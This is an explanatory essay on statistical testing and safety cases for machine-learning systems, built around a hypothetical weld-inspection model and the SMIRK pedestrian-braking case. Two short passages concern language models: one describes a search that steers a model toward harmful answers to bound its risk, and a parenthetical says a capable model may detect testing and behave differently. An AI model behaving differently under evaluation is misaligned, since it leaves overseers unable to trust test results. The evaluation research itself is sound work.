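The last row of the table matters most for rare, severe failures. This problem arose decades ago in aviation, with a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each critical system. But Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification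 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, running a single copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Prior knowledge helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another T. That observer therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even odds of a billion more. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must have nearly that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

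Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults turn up first. In a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time between failures grew about 3.7-fold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Combining several systems helps only if they fail on different inputs. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each answer, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. At one run per second, the chance of a wrong vote in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the errors are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they aren't. The pipeline company had the same problem, because its inspectors and its model may both miss the same faint cracks.

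Computers are now much cheaper, so a team can run millions of simulated cases overnight. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge this but note that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing software works properly and whether the answers it treats as correct really are. Three million simulated X-rays would satisfy the formula, but they would be evidence about real welds only to the extent that the simulated cracks look like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

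The same arithmetic applies to harmful answers from language models. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled many answers to a single prompt and used a classifier to label each as harmful or harmless. If no harmful answer appears, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of harm is zero, and the upper bound is still above zero. The researchers therefore developed a search that steers the model toward harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If the classifier is right, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. The search can therefore prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but finding little harm doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the search may have missed some harmful answers.

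### Many requirements and many attempts

If a model must pass a separate test for every requirement, adding tests does not raise the risk of releasing a model that breaks one of them. Suppose a model breaks R1. It will pass the R1 test by luck at most 5% of the time, and having to pass tests for R2 and R3 as well can only make its release less likely. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proved more generally that testing each property separately and accepting a product only if it passes every test keeps the risk of accepting a bad product at the chosen level. This guarantee no longer holds if the company releases a model that has passed only "most" of its tests.

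Each extra test is another chance for a good model to fail. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Tests that share images aren't independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 90%. For a 90% chance of passing ten independent tests, the model needs about a 99% chance on each. A company that adds requirements without adding data will reject more good models, and will probably feel pressure to relax its limits.

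Repeated attempts raise the risk of a wrong release. Suppose the team trains ten models, each with a true miss rate just above 2%, and tests each on a fresh set of cracked welds. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Under the rule allowing 12 misses in 1,000, it is about 32%, because each model has only a 3.8% chance of passing. The company would release the model that passed, and its record would show one well-designed test and a clear pass.

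To keep the total risk at 5%, the team can divide it among the attempts. Ten attempts at 0.5% each would allow 9 misses in 1,000 on each attempt instead of 12. The team has to decide beforehand how many attempts it will make, and record the failed ones. Extensions to a test also have to be planned and counted, because a team that sees 15 misses, collects another 1,000 welds and recalculates the bound as if it had always planned to test 2,000 has made a second attempt.

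Few teams can afford 1,000 fresh cracked welds for each attempt. If they reuse the old ones, the 40% no longer applies, and the risk may be higher, since each new version tends to suit those welds better. A simple precaution is to use one set of images for the early rounds of testing and lock away another for the final test. (Comparing a new version with an old one on the same images requires a different calculation.)

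### When the arithmetic doesn't hold

Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong on a given input, but its inputs arrive unpredictably. The weld model's chance of failure therefore comes from which images it receives, and the 2.3% bound holds only if the test welds arrive in the same way as welds in the field. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) list three conditions: the developers must not have used the test data to build the model, the data must represent the conditions of use, and the labels must be correct. The binomial formula also requires the cases to be independent.

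Welds that come in groups are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 cracked welds come from 50 sites, 20 from each. Welds at the same site share a crew, an X-ray unit and perhaps a bad batch of steel, so if the model misses one crack there, it is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between results at the same site is 0.1, the 1,000 welds provide about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)), and the bound rises from 2.3% to about 3%. Visiting more sites would help more than X-raying more welds at the same sites.

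A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Nazeri and colleagues' bounds apply to one fixed prompt, so even thousands of samples establish nothing about the next prompt. Results also depend on the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. With the same model and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Tests run at one setting therefore don't measure how the model behaves when deployed at another.

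If the team sets a separate limit for each pipe diameter, each limit needs its own sample. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cracked welds come from the widest pipes, and the model misses 10 of those and 5 of the rest. It misses 10% of cracks in the widest pipes, with an upper bound of 16.4%, and about 0.6% elsewhere. Even with no misses among the 100, the bound would be about 3%, so the company couldn't show that the model meets a 2% limit in wide pipes. It needs at least 149 cracked welds for every group that has its own 2% limit. With many small groups, collecting that many welds becomes impractical, and the company has to decide which groups matter enough to test separately.

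Some images will come from outside the operating domain. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the model fails on all of them. If 0.5% of the cracked welds that crews submit are in the wrong kind of steel, and the company wants the 2% limit to hold for everything submitted, the test has to show a miss rate of no more than about 1.5% on the rest. That would reduce the acceptable misses from 12 to 8.

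Wrong labels can distort the result even more. If an expert has labelled 5 cracked welds as sound and the model agrees, the true count is 20 misses in 1,005, or almost exactly 2%. Labelling a sound weld as cracked makes the model look worse than it is, because correctly passing that weld counts as a miss. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a car that must recognise stop signs may miss at most 0.2% of them. To show this with 99.99% confidence, a test on 100,000 images must produce fewer than 149 misses. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and each wrong label could hide a miss, that number drops to 64. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but images that confuse a labeller are likely to confuse the model as well. Kläs and colleagues add that making the labels accurate enough to ignore the problem would usually be unreasonably expensive.

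The remaining condition is that the test data be new to the model. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that many developers use, are often published online, and some of their questions can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can let the model score well by remembering answers. Suppose 300 of the weld model's 1,000 cracked test images were also in its training set, and it got all 300 right. It would then have missed 15 of the 700 new images, or 2.1%, which is over the limit even before allowing for luck.

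Contamination is easier to prevent with welds than with text. The company can use only X-rays taken after training ended, and keep all images of the same weld on the same side of the split between training and test data. Removing identical files isn't enough, since two photographs of one crack differ in every pixel and still give the answer away. Language models learn from huge collections of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, and a benchmark question may appear there in translation or as part of a forum discussion. Private questions written after training are the safest choice, though they stop being new once developers have used them to improve the model. (A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which no amount of fresh data prevents.)

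A larger sample doesn't fix any of these problems. If the test images are easier than those from the field, testing ten times as many will make the estimate more precise, but the estimate will still overstate how well the system performs in the field.

### Adjusting for the conditions of use

If the test contains the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions, the team can correct for this by weighting the results. In the wide-pipe example, 10% of the cracked test welds came from the widest pipes. The system missed 10% of those welds and 0.56% of the other cracked welds. If the company expects the widest pipes to account for 30% of the cracked welds in use, its estimate of the miss rate becomes 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.56%, or about 3.4%. This is a clear failure, although the same 15 misses came to only 1.5% before weighting.

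Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea on a much finer scale. They start from the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in actual use, and proceed in four steps:

1. They divide the possible inputs into cells, small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer.
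2. They use operating data to estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur.
3. They test the model on random inputs from each cell to estimate its error rate there.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, add up the results, and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty in both estimates.

One of their examples is an artificial problem in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, but the estimate weighted by how often inputs fall in each cell was 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The plain average would have understated the error rate users would see.

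The model's error rate on ordinary test data, however, was 1.8%, more than three times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low error rate across cells as a sign that the model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But they also assume that their data reflect actual use. If they do, the ordinary test error and the weighted estimate measure the same quantity and should be similar. Part of the gap may come from cells that contain no data, where the method treats the model's most common answer as correct. A model that is consistently wrong in such a cell therefore gets a perfect score.

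The upper bound also looks doubtful. Dong and colleagues report 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but their formula gives about 0.88% with the variance they list. The reported figure matches the formula only if the numbers listed as variances are standard deviations.

Images make this harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a handful of numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a random sample of cells. They assume that this sampling is the main source of uncertainty and ignore errors in the profile and in the cells' error rates. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. For the robot, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a model more robust.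 Adversarial training lowered average precision, a measure of how well the robot detects signs, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The reliability estimates indicated that the gain in robustness might not be worth this loss, whereas an assessment of robustness alone could have favoured the less reliable model.

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions and concede that the one about data reflecting actual use may fail, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples of each class. For the weld model, grouping welds by a few features that engineers understand, such as pipe diameter and steel type, is probably better than using thousands of cells. The company can count how many welds of each kind its crews inspect and update the weights when the mix changes. Cracks are harder to count. The company can only estimate the share of cracked welds in wide pipes, so it should repeat the calculation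 with the highest share it considers plausible.

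## Arguing from test results to a claim about the system

A confidence bound describes how often the model misses cracks, but the pipeline company has to decide whether to let its inspectors use the system on a working pipeline.

Suppose the team retrains the model and tests the new version on another 1,000 cracked field welds. The first attempt used up 3.8 of the 5 percentage points of risk that the team was willing to take, so the team now allows only 10 misses. A model with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 1% chance of missing 10 or fewer. The new version misses 9, so it passes R1, and it also passes R2 and R3.

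The engineer responsible for the pipeline could still have good reasons to reject the model. A 2% miss rate might leave too many dangerous cracks in service, which would make R1 the wrong requirement. The expert who labelled the images might have overlooked the faintest cracks, in which case the test measured how well the model finds easy ones. Next year's crews might work on pipes unlike those in the test. Running the test again wouldn't resolve these doubts. Someone has to argue that the requirement is adequate, that the test shows whether the model meets it, and that the test conditions represent those in use, and write the argument down so that others can challenge it.

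### Drawing the argument

Researchers at the University of York started developing Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s as a way to draw an argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation, now looks after it, and the current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The notation has six main elements:

- A goal is a claim.
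- A strategy explains how several smaller goals add up to the goal above them.
- A solution is a reference to an item of evidence.
- Context fixes the meaning of a goal or strategy, for example by naming the pipes it covers.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification gives the reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy.

Authors usually start by stating the main claim and defining its terms. They then choose a strategy and split the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle. A hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has developed yet. Loops are forbidden, so a claim can't support itself.

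The list below sets out a small argument for the weld model. The notes in brackets show whether each of the lowest-level claims rests on data or on judgement.

- Goal 1: The company can safely use the system to check welds.
    - Context: The agreed pipe diameters, steel and X-ray equipment. An inspector reads every image, and looks again if the model flags a weld that the inspector has passed.
    - Strategy: Limit the share of cracks that get past both the inspector and the model.
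        - Goal 2: The pipeline is safe enough if at most 2% of cracked welds get past both. (Judgement, based on an analysis of what a missed crack can do)
        - Goal 3: At most 2% of cracked welds get past both.
            - Strategy: Assume that the inspector overlooks every crack the model misses.
                - Justification: Nobody has measured how often they miss the same cracks.
                - Goal 4: The model misses at most 2% of cracked welds in the field.
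                    - Assumption: The model's misses are independent of one another. (Judgement)
                    - Goal 5: The model missed 9 of the 1,000 cracked welds in the test. (Data)
                        - Solution: The stored test result.
                    - Goal 6: The test welds resemble the welds in the field. (Data and judgement)
                        - Solution: Counts of diameters, steels and crews in the test set and in the inspection logs.
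                    - Goal 7: The labels are correct. (Judgement)
                        - Solution: The expert's notes on each image.
                - Goal 8: An inspector who looks again at a flagged crack finds it. (Judgement)

Only Goal 5 rests on data alone. For Goal 6, the team can count pipe diameters and steels, but somebody has to judge that other factors, such as the age of the X-ray units, don't matter.

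Goal 8 reveals a mistake in how the team derived R1. The team overlooked that the inspector can dismiss a correct flag when it reasoned that if the model misses at most 2% of cracks, at most 2% can get past both readers. Suppose the model misses exactly 2% of cracks, and the inspector overlooks those and another 8%. The model flags that 8%, but the inspector wrongly dismisses one in twenty of those flags. Then 2.4% of cracks get past both, although the model meets R1. Most of the model's flags are false alarms, so an occasional wrong dismissal is quite likely. No test of the model alone could have revealed this mistake, but it is fairly easy to see once someone has to write down why Goal 3 follows from the goals below it.

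The team could have left out Goal 8 and drawn a diagram that looked just as complete. As SCSC emphasises, the notation documents an argument but doesn't establish its truth.

### What the evidence measured

The claims-arguments-evidence form has much the same structure, with claims in place of goals, arguments in place of strategies, and evidence in place of solutions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, attach evidence in two steps, a refinement worth copying in either notation. In the lower step, the evidence supports a claim about "something measured". In the upper step, that claim supports one about "something useful". In the weld argument, Goal 5 is the measured claim and Goal 4 is the useful one. Goals 6 and 7 and the assumption of independence have to justify the step from Goal 5 to Goal 4.

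Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back damaged. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the armour should go on the engines, although the figures seemed to favour the fuselage. The count covered only planes that had returned, and he inferred that most planes hit in the engines had not.

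The company's test set has a similar flaw, since it contains only cracks that somebody has already found.

### Connecting the argument to the data

The engineer who writes the argument often isn't the person who runs the tests, and the two use different software. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a framework that tries to connect their work. It comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, the University of York and two companies. It works in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code and its output, which many data scientists use every day.

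In pyAC, a claim either splits into subclaims or refers to its evidence. A measure is a type of check that could support the claim, such as a search for wrong labels. A blueprint is a notebook with step-by-step instructions for one way of carrying out the check. When a data scientist runs the blueprint on a real project, the filled-in notebook becomes the evidence. It contains the code, the output, the versions of the model and data, and a written conclusion about what the result contributes to the claim. The data scientist can export it as a web page or PDF and attach it to the argument in the safety engineer's own tool.

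Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate this on images of traffic signs. An algorithm in the notebook flags labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks them and corrects any errors. The weld team could do the same for Goal 7. This should catch a sound weld accidentally labelled as cracked, but not a crack that neither the expert nor the algorithm can detect. Someone still has to write the conclusion, and pyAC can't check whether it follows from the output. The demonstration covers one fragment of an assurance case and doesn't measure whether the framework saves time or improves the evidence. Jöckel and colleagues plan to connect the framework to AMLAS, York's set of ready-made argument patterns for learned components.

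A claim about the system can rest on a runtime monitor as well as on the model's test result. In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, an allowance for images from outside the operating domain lowers the maximum miss rate allowed in the test from 0.2% to about 0.15%. They then add a monitor that warns the car when an answer looks unreliable. If the monitor catches 85 of 200 dangerous errors in a test, they can claim with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least about 30% of such errors. This raises the maximum allowed miss rate to about 0.21%.

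They are more cautious about software that detects unfamiliar images. Measuring how well it works would require a representative sample of everything outside the operating domain, which nobody has. They recommend using such software but leaving its effect out of the calculation. The calculation can include a satellite-navigation check that the car is still in Germany, because the effect of that check can be estimated. Similarly, the weld system could refuse an image if the job sheet lists the wrong pipe diameter.

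A second branch of their argument covers whether the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Without it, a team whose model met the 2% limit would have no reason to make an easy change that would halve the number of misses.

### Recording the doubts

So far the argument contains only reasons to accept the system. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses a separate term for each kind. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a report of cracks that both readers missed. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that the expert labelled the last 300 images late at night. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even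 if the evidence is sound. In SCSC's example, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph. The speed may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the car is on a private road.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building assurance cases that Bloomfield and Rushby first set out in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want every step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. They also want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that the people making it have considered all credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection would change the decision.

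Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how their software handles objections in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. A reviewer can attach an objection to any part of the argument, even if it is only a vague feeling that something is missing. The affected claim and every claim above it immediately become "unsupported", and somebody has to investigate. If the objection is right, the team must change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is insignificant. If the objection is wrong, the claims recover, and the objection stays on file for anyone who later has the same worry.

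A reviewer might object that the model's misses may not be independent, because the 1,000 welds came from 50 sites, 20 from each. If results at the same site had a correlation of 0.1, the 95% bound on the miss rate would rise from about 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the test would no longer support Goal 4. The team can check for this correlation by counting the pairs of misses from the same site in its existing data. It would expect about nine such pairs if the correlation were 0.1, and fewer than one if the misses were independent. If the 9 misses came from 9 different sites, the reviewer should probably withdraw the objection.

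An objection to Goal 8 would be harder to answer. The team would need a trial in which inspectors respond to real flags, or a stricter limit in R1 to leave room for wrong dismissals. Until it has one of these, Goals 1 and 3 are unsupported. The inspectors may be careful enough for both goals to be true, but the company doesn't have a good reason to believe it.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* was an early attempt to have a language model supply the objections. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in experiments where models such as ChatGPT translated claims into a fixed format that other software could analyse. Asking a language model for objections is probably safer than asking it to write the argument, because an engineer can quickly reject a bad objection, but reviewers might all miss the flaws in a fluent paragraph supporting Goal 8.

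Bloomfield and Rushby argue that any step weaker than a deductive one must have a gap, which may hide a safety flaw. SCSC warns reviewers against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument", since someone can always think of another circumstance that would break an inference. For a learned model, both have a point. Adding a claim (Goal 6) that the test welds resemble field welds in every way that matters makes the step from Goal 5 to Goal 4 deductive, apart from the statistical risk. This moves the uncertainty into Goal 6 without reducing it, but a welding engineer can read and dispute Goal 6, which is better than leaving the assumption unstated.

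The work also has no natural end. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier models, treats a case as incomplete until every potential defeater has been dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt. It notes that the order in which defeaters are addressed can make a big difference to the effort. The weld team should start with objections to Goal 2, because if a 2% limit isn't safe enough, the team will have to repeat most of the other work.

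### A probability for the whole case

Could the company combine all its doubts into one number, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe?

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why such a number would be useful for aircraft software. A failure-free test on its own gives only even odds that the software will run for the same length of time again without failure. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, the same test makes it likely that the system will run for ten times as long without failure. Nobody can make that argument for the weld model, because it does miss cracks, but the company might still want to know how far to trust its conclusion.

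The simplest method is to multiply. Suppose the engineer is 95% sure of each of the six statements at the ends of the weld argument: Goals 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the assumption of independence. (This 95% is a degree of belief and has nothing to do with the 95% in a confidence bound.) Multiplying gives

```
0.95^6 = 0.735
```

or about 74% for Goal 1. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which come to 6 × 5% = 30%, and leaves 70%.

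Now suppose the team deletes Goal 8. With five statements left, the product rises to 77%, so the calculated confidence increases because the argument omits the inspectors. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity, but answer that Goal 3 no longer follows without Goal 8, so reviewers should reject the argument before calculating its confidence. They also attach little significance to the absolute values, and use them mainly to compare arguments about the same system or to find the weak parts of one.

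Other methods have similar problems. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which represent how the probability of each statement depends on others. Another five used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which try to separate doubt from ignorance. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the methods' inventors had published and found that every method could give implausible results. They also noticed that the inventors seldom tested their methods with controlled experiments or historical cases, and that most presented one example in which the answer looked reasonable.

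Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they try to check whether the argument is sound and measure its strength at the same time. Their own approach, which checks soundness first, seems sensible, but as of 2024 they had not yet tried it on Graydon and Holloway's examples. Another method uses elementary probability bounds, and its developers report that it withstands those examples. Even so, a calculation can't be more reliable than the engineer's guess that Goal 8 should be rated 95% and not 80%. The company would do better to report the bound on the miss rate and list the judgements beside it, with the name of whoever made each one.

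Numbers are more useful for deciding which evidence to collect next. One measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probability of a claim C before and after seeing evidence E:

```
support = log10( P(C given E) / P(C) )
```

If evidence raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%, its support for the claim is 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". The measure is higher for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After 1,000 field images, another 1,000 from the same crews would surprise nobody and might raise the expert's confidence from 90% to 92%, a support of about 0.01. Cutting open some welds that everybody had passed as sound could change the expert's confidence much more, in either direction.

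### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and then exploded. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). It was full of errors, missed the key dangers, and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. When everyone already believes a safety case's main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, the remaining work is to fill in the boxes underneath. The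 review also criticised consultants for producing GSN charts that could be yards long.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It describes the accident report as citing the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave's report was less hostile to safety cases than this suggests. He wanted to keep them, but make them much shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk.

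The Nimrod's safety case came decades after the design, when changing the aircraft was expensive and everybody had a reason to find it safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* now advises new projects to draw the diagram early and use it to plan what evidence to collect. If the weld team had drawn its argument before the first test, it could have included inspectors in the trial from the start. But this only helps if people are willing to change the design when they can't support one of the diagram's claims.

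### Looking for reasons to say yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, considers confirmation bias a central problem with them. People asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, makes the same argument and adds that reviewers also have this bias. The writer considers most published safety cases incorrect, and thinks fixed rules based on past accidents would work better unless someone finds a way to counter the bias.

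Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work with safety cases, but in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* they accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. They reject some other criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. Fixed rules are also a weak alternative for machine learning because there are few past accidents to base them on. Nobody knows enough about how weld models fail to write a rule like the law that required two shafts in every mine.

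Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers guard against bias by deliberately raising doubts, called defeaters, about their own arguments. In a more radical version, eliminative argumentation, developers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. Hawkins also proposes a method for writing safety cases that is meant to counter confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork. But a team that wants its system approved can list many weak objections and refute them all. The weld team's reviewers should therefore include someone who loses nothing if the company rejects the model, and preferably someone who has seen a cracked pipe fail.

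### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Leveson's paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson of the consultancy Noetic Group disputes this in a review of the paper. Even if it is true, the comparison would prove little, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous however it is regulated, and the British offshore industry adopted safety cases because of a disaster. Aircraft have an excellent safety record and don't need safety cases for certification, but this is weak evidence against safety cases for the same reason.

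Comparing an industry before and after it adopts safety cases is a little better, but rules, equipment and management usually change at the same time. Major accidents are also so rare that it could take decades to see a difference.

Habli and colleagues complain that researchers have worked a lot on how to structure, review and automatically generate safety cases, but very little on whether safety cases work. They want researchers to collect the specific claims that supporters make and test each one. Some of these tests wouldn't need accident data. For example, researchers could remove Goal 8 from the weld argument, give the rest to fifty engineers as a GSN diagram and to another fifty as ordinary prose, and count how many in each group ask what happens when an inspector ignores a flag.

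## A complete example: emergency braking for pedestrians

SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Unlike the hypothetical weld model, it has been built, though it runs only in a simulator. Its developers published the whole safety case for its learned component, so outsiders can trace each claim down to the test counts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-year project, in which the Swedish research institute RISE worked with several engineering companies. The project team wanted a public example because standards specify what a safety case must cover but leave the details to developers.

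SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead of the car. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a learned model searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second learned model checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data (an out-of-distribution check). A few hand-written rules then reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

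The team kept the operating domain very small so that it could finish the safety case. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

### The AMLAS method

The team followed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out this method at the University of York. It starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and leads through six stages to a safety case for the learned component:

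| Stage | Task | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet, and in what setting | Pedestrian recognition has to control two hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into requirements on the model, and review them | 12 requirements |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | 5,028 simulated scenarios, in three separate sets |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, record the decisions and run internal tests | 139,526 test images |
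| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on training | 208,884 further images |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test the whole | 76 simulated drives |

A failed test can send the team back to any earlier stage. The team produces or collects 34 artifacts: the documents, data sets, logs and results that the safety case uses. Twelve of them are arguments, because each stage has a blank argument pattern and a completed version. A pattern is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with gaps for the details. The first pattern's main claim is that a component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, and the team fills in the component, requirements and environment. Patterns save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

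### From two hazards to twelve requirements

At a workshop, people from all the partner organisations identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking. That can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

One system requirement, that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, covers both hazards. The team split this into two requirements on the learned component. The component must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds (the "if"), and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data (the "only if"). The second requirement is narrower than the original "only if" condition, because an object that closely resembles the training pedestrians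 could cause ghost braking without breaching the requirement.

The team then added six numerical requirements:

- Recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres, or one in 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
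- Locate pedestrians to within 50 cm.
- Process at least ten images a second.

The 80-metre distance makes sense because a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The percentages have a weaker basis, since the team did not derive them from an acceptable number of accidents. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team adapted other figures from earlier research and checked that SMIRK could meet them.

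Paterson and colleagues outline how to connect a required detection rate to harm, using a car that must recognise stop signs. They start from how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful driver, and consider how many signs it will pass. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the car can miss the sign in some of them and still stop. They then require the car to detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, but don't show the arithmetic behind that figure.

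The last four requirements concern robustness. The component must work throughout the operating domain, whatever an upright pedestrian's pose, size or appearance. SMIRK isn't designed to recognise someone lying on the road.

The requirements on size and appearance resulted from a Fagan inspection, a formal document review method from the 1970s. Each reviewer received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise, and inspected the document alone. Two weeks later they met to compare their findings. The lead authors used the separate findings to estimate how much work remained, since more overlap between reviewers suggests that fewer problems are left to find. After the corrections, whoever had raised a problem checked that it was fixed.

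The team inspected the data specification in the same way. All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development, but they were employed by the organisations involved in the project, and an outside reviewer might have asked where the 93% figure came from.

### Data from a simulator

The specification groups 20 data requirements under four headings from Ashmore and colleagues: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A table links them to the model requirements. For example, the requirement to recognise pedestrians leads to a requirement for images of people at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

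The simulator had eight human figures, of which four were men, three were women and one was a boy. This mix roughly matches the victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with some extra women for fairness. The team ran each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and also sent five grey shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road. The simulator recorded each figure's exact position, so nobody had to label images by hand.

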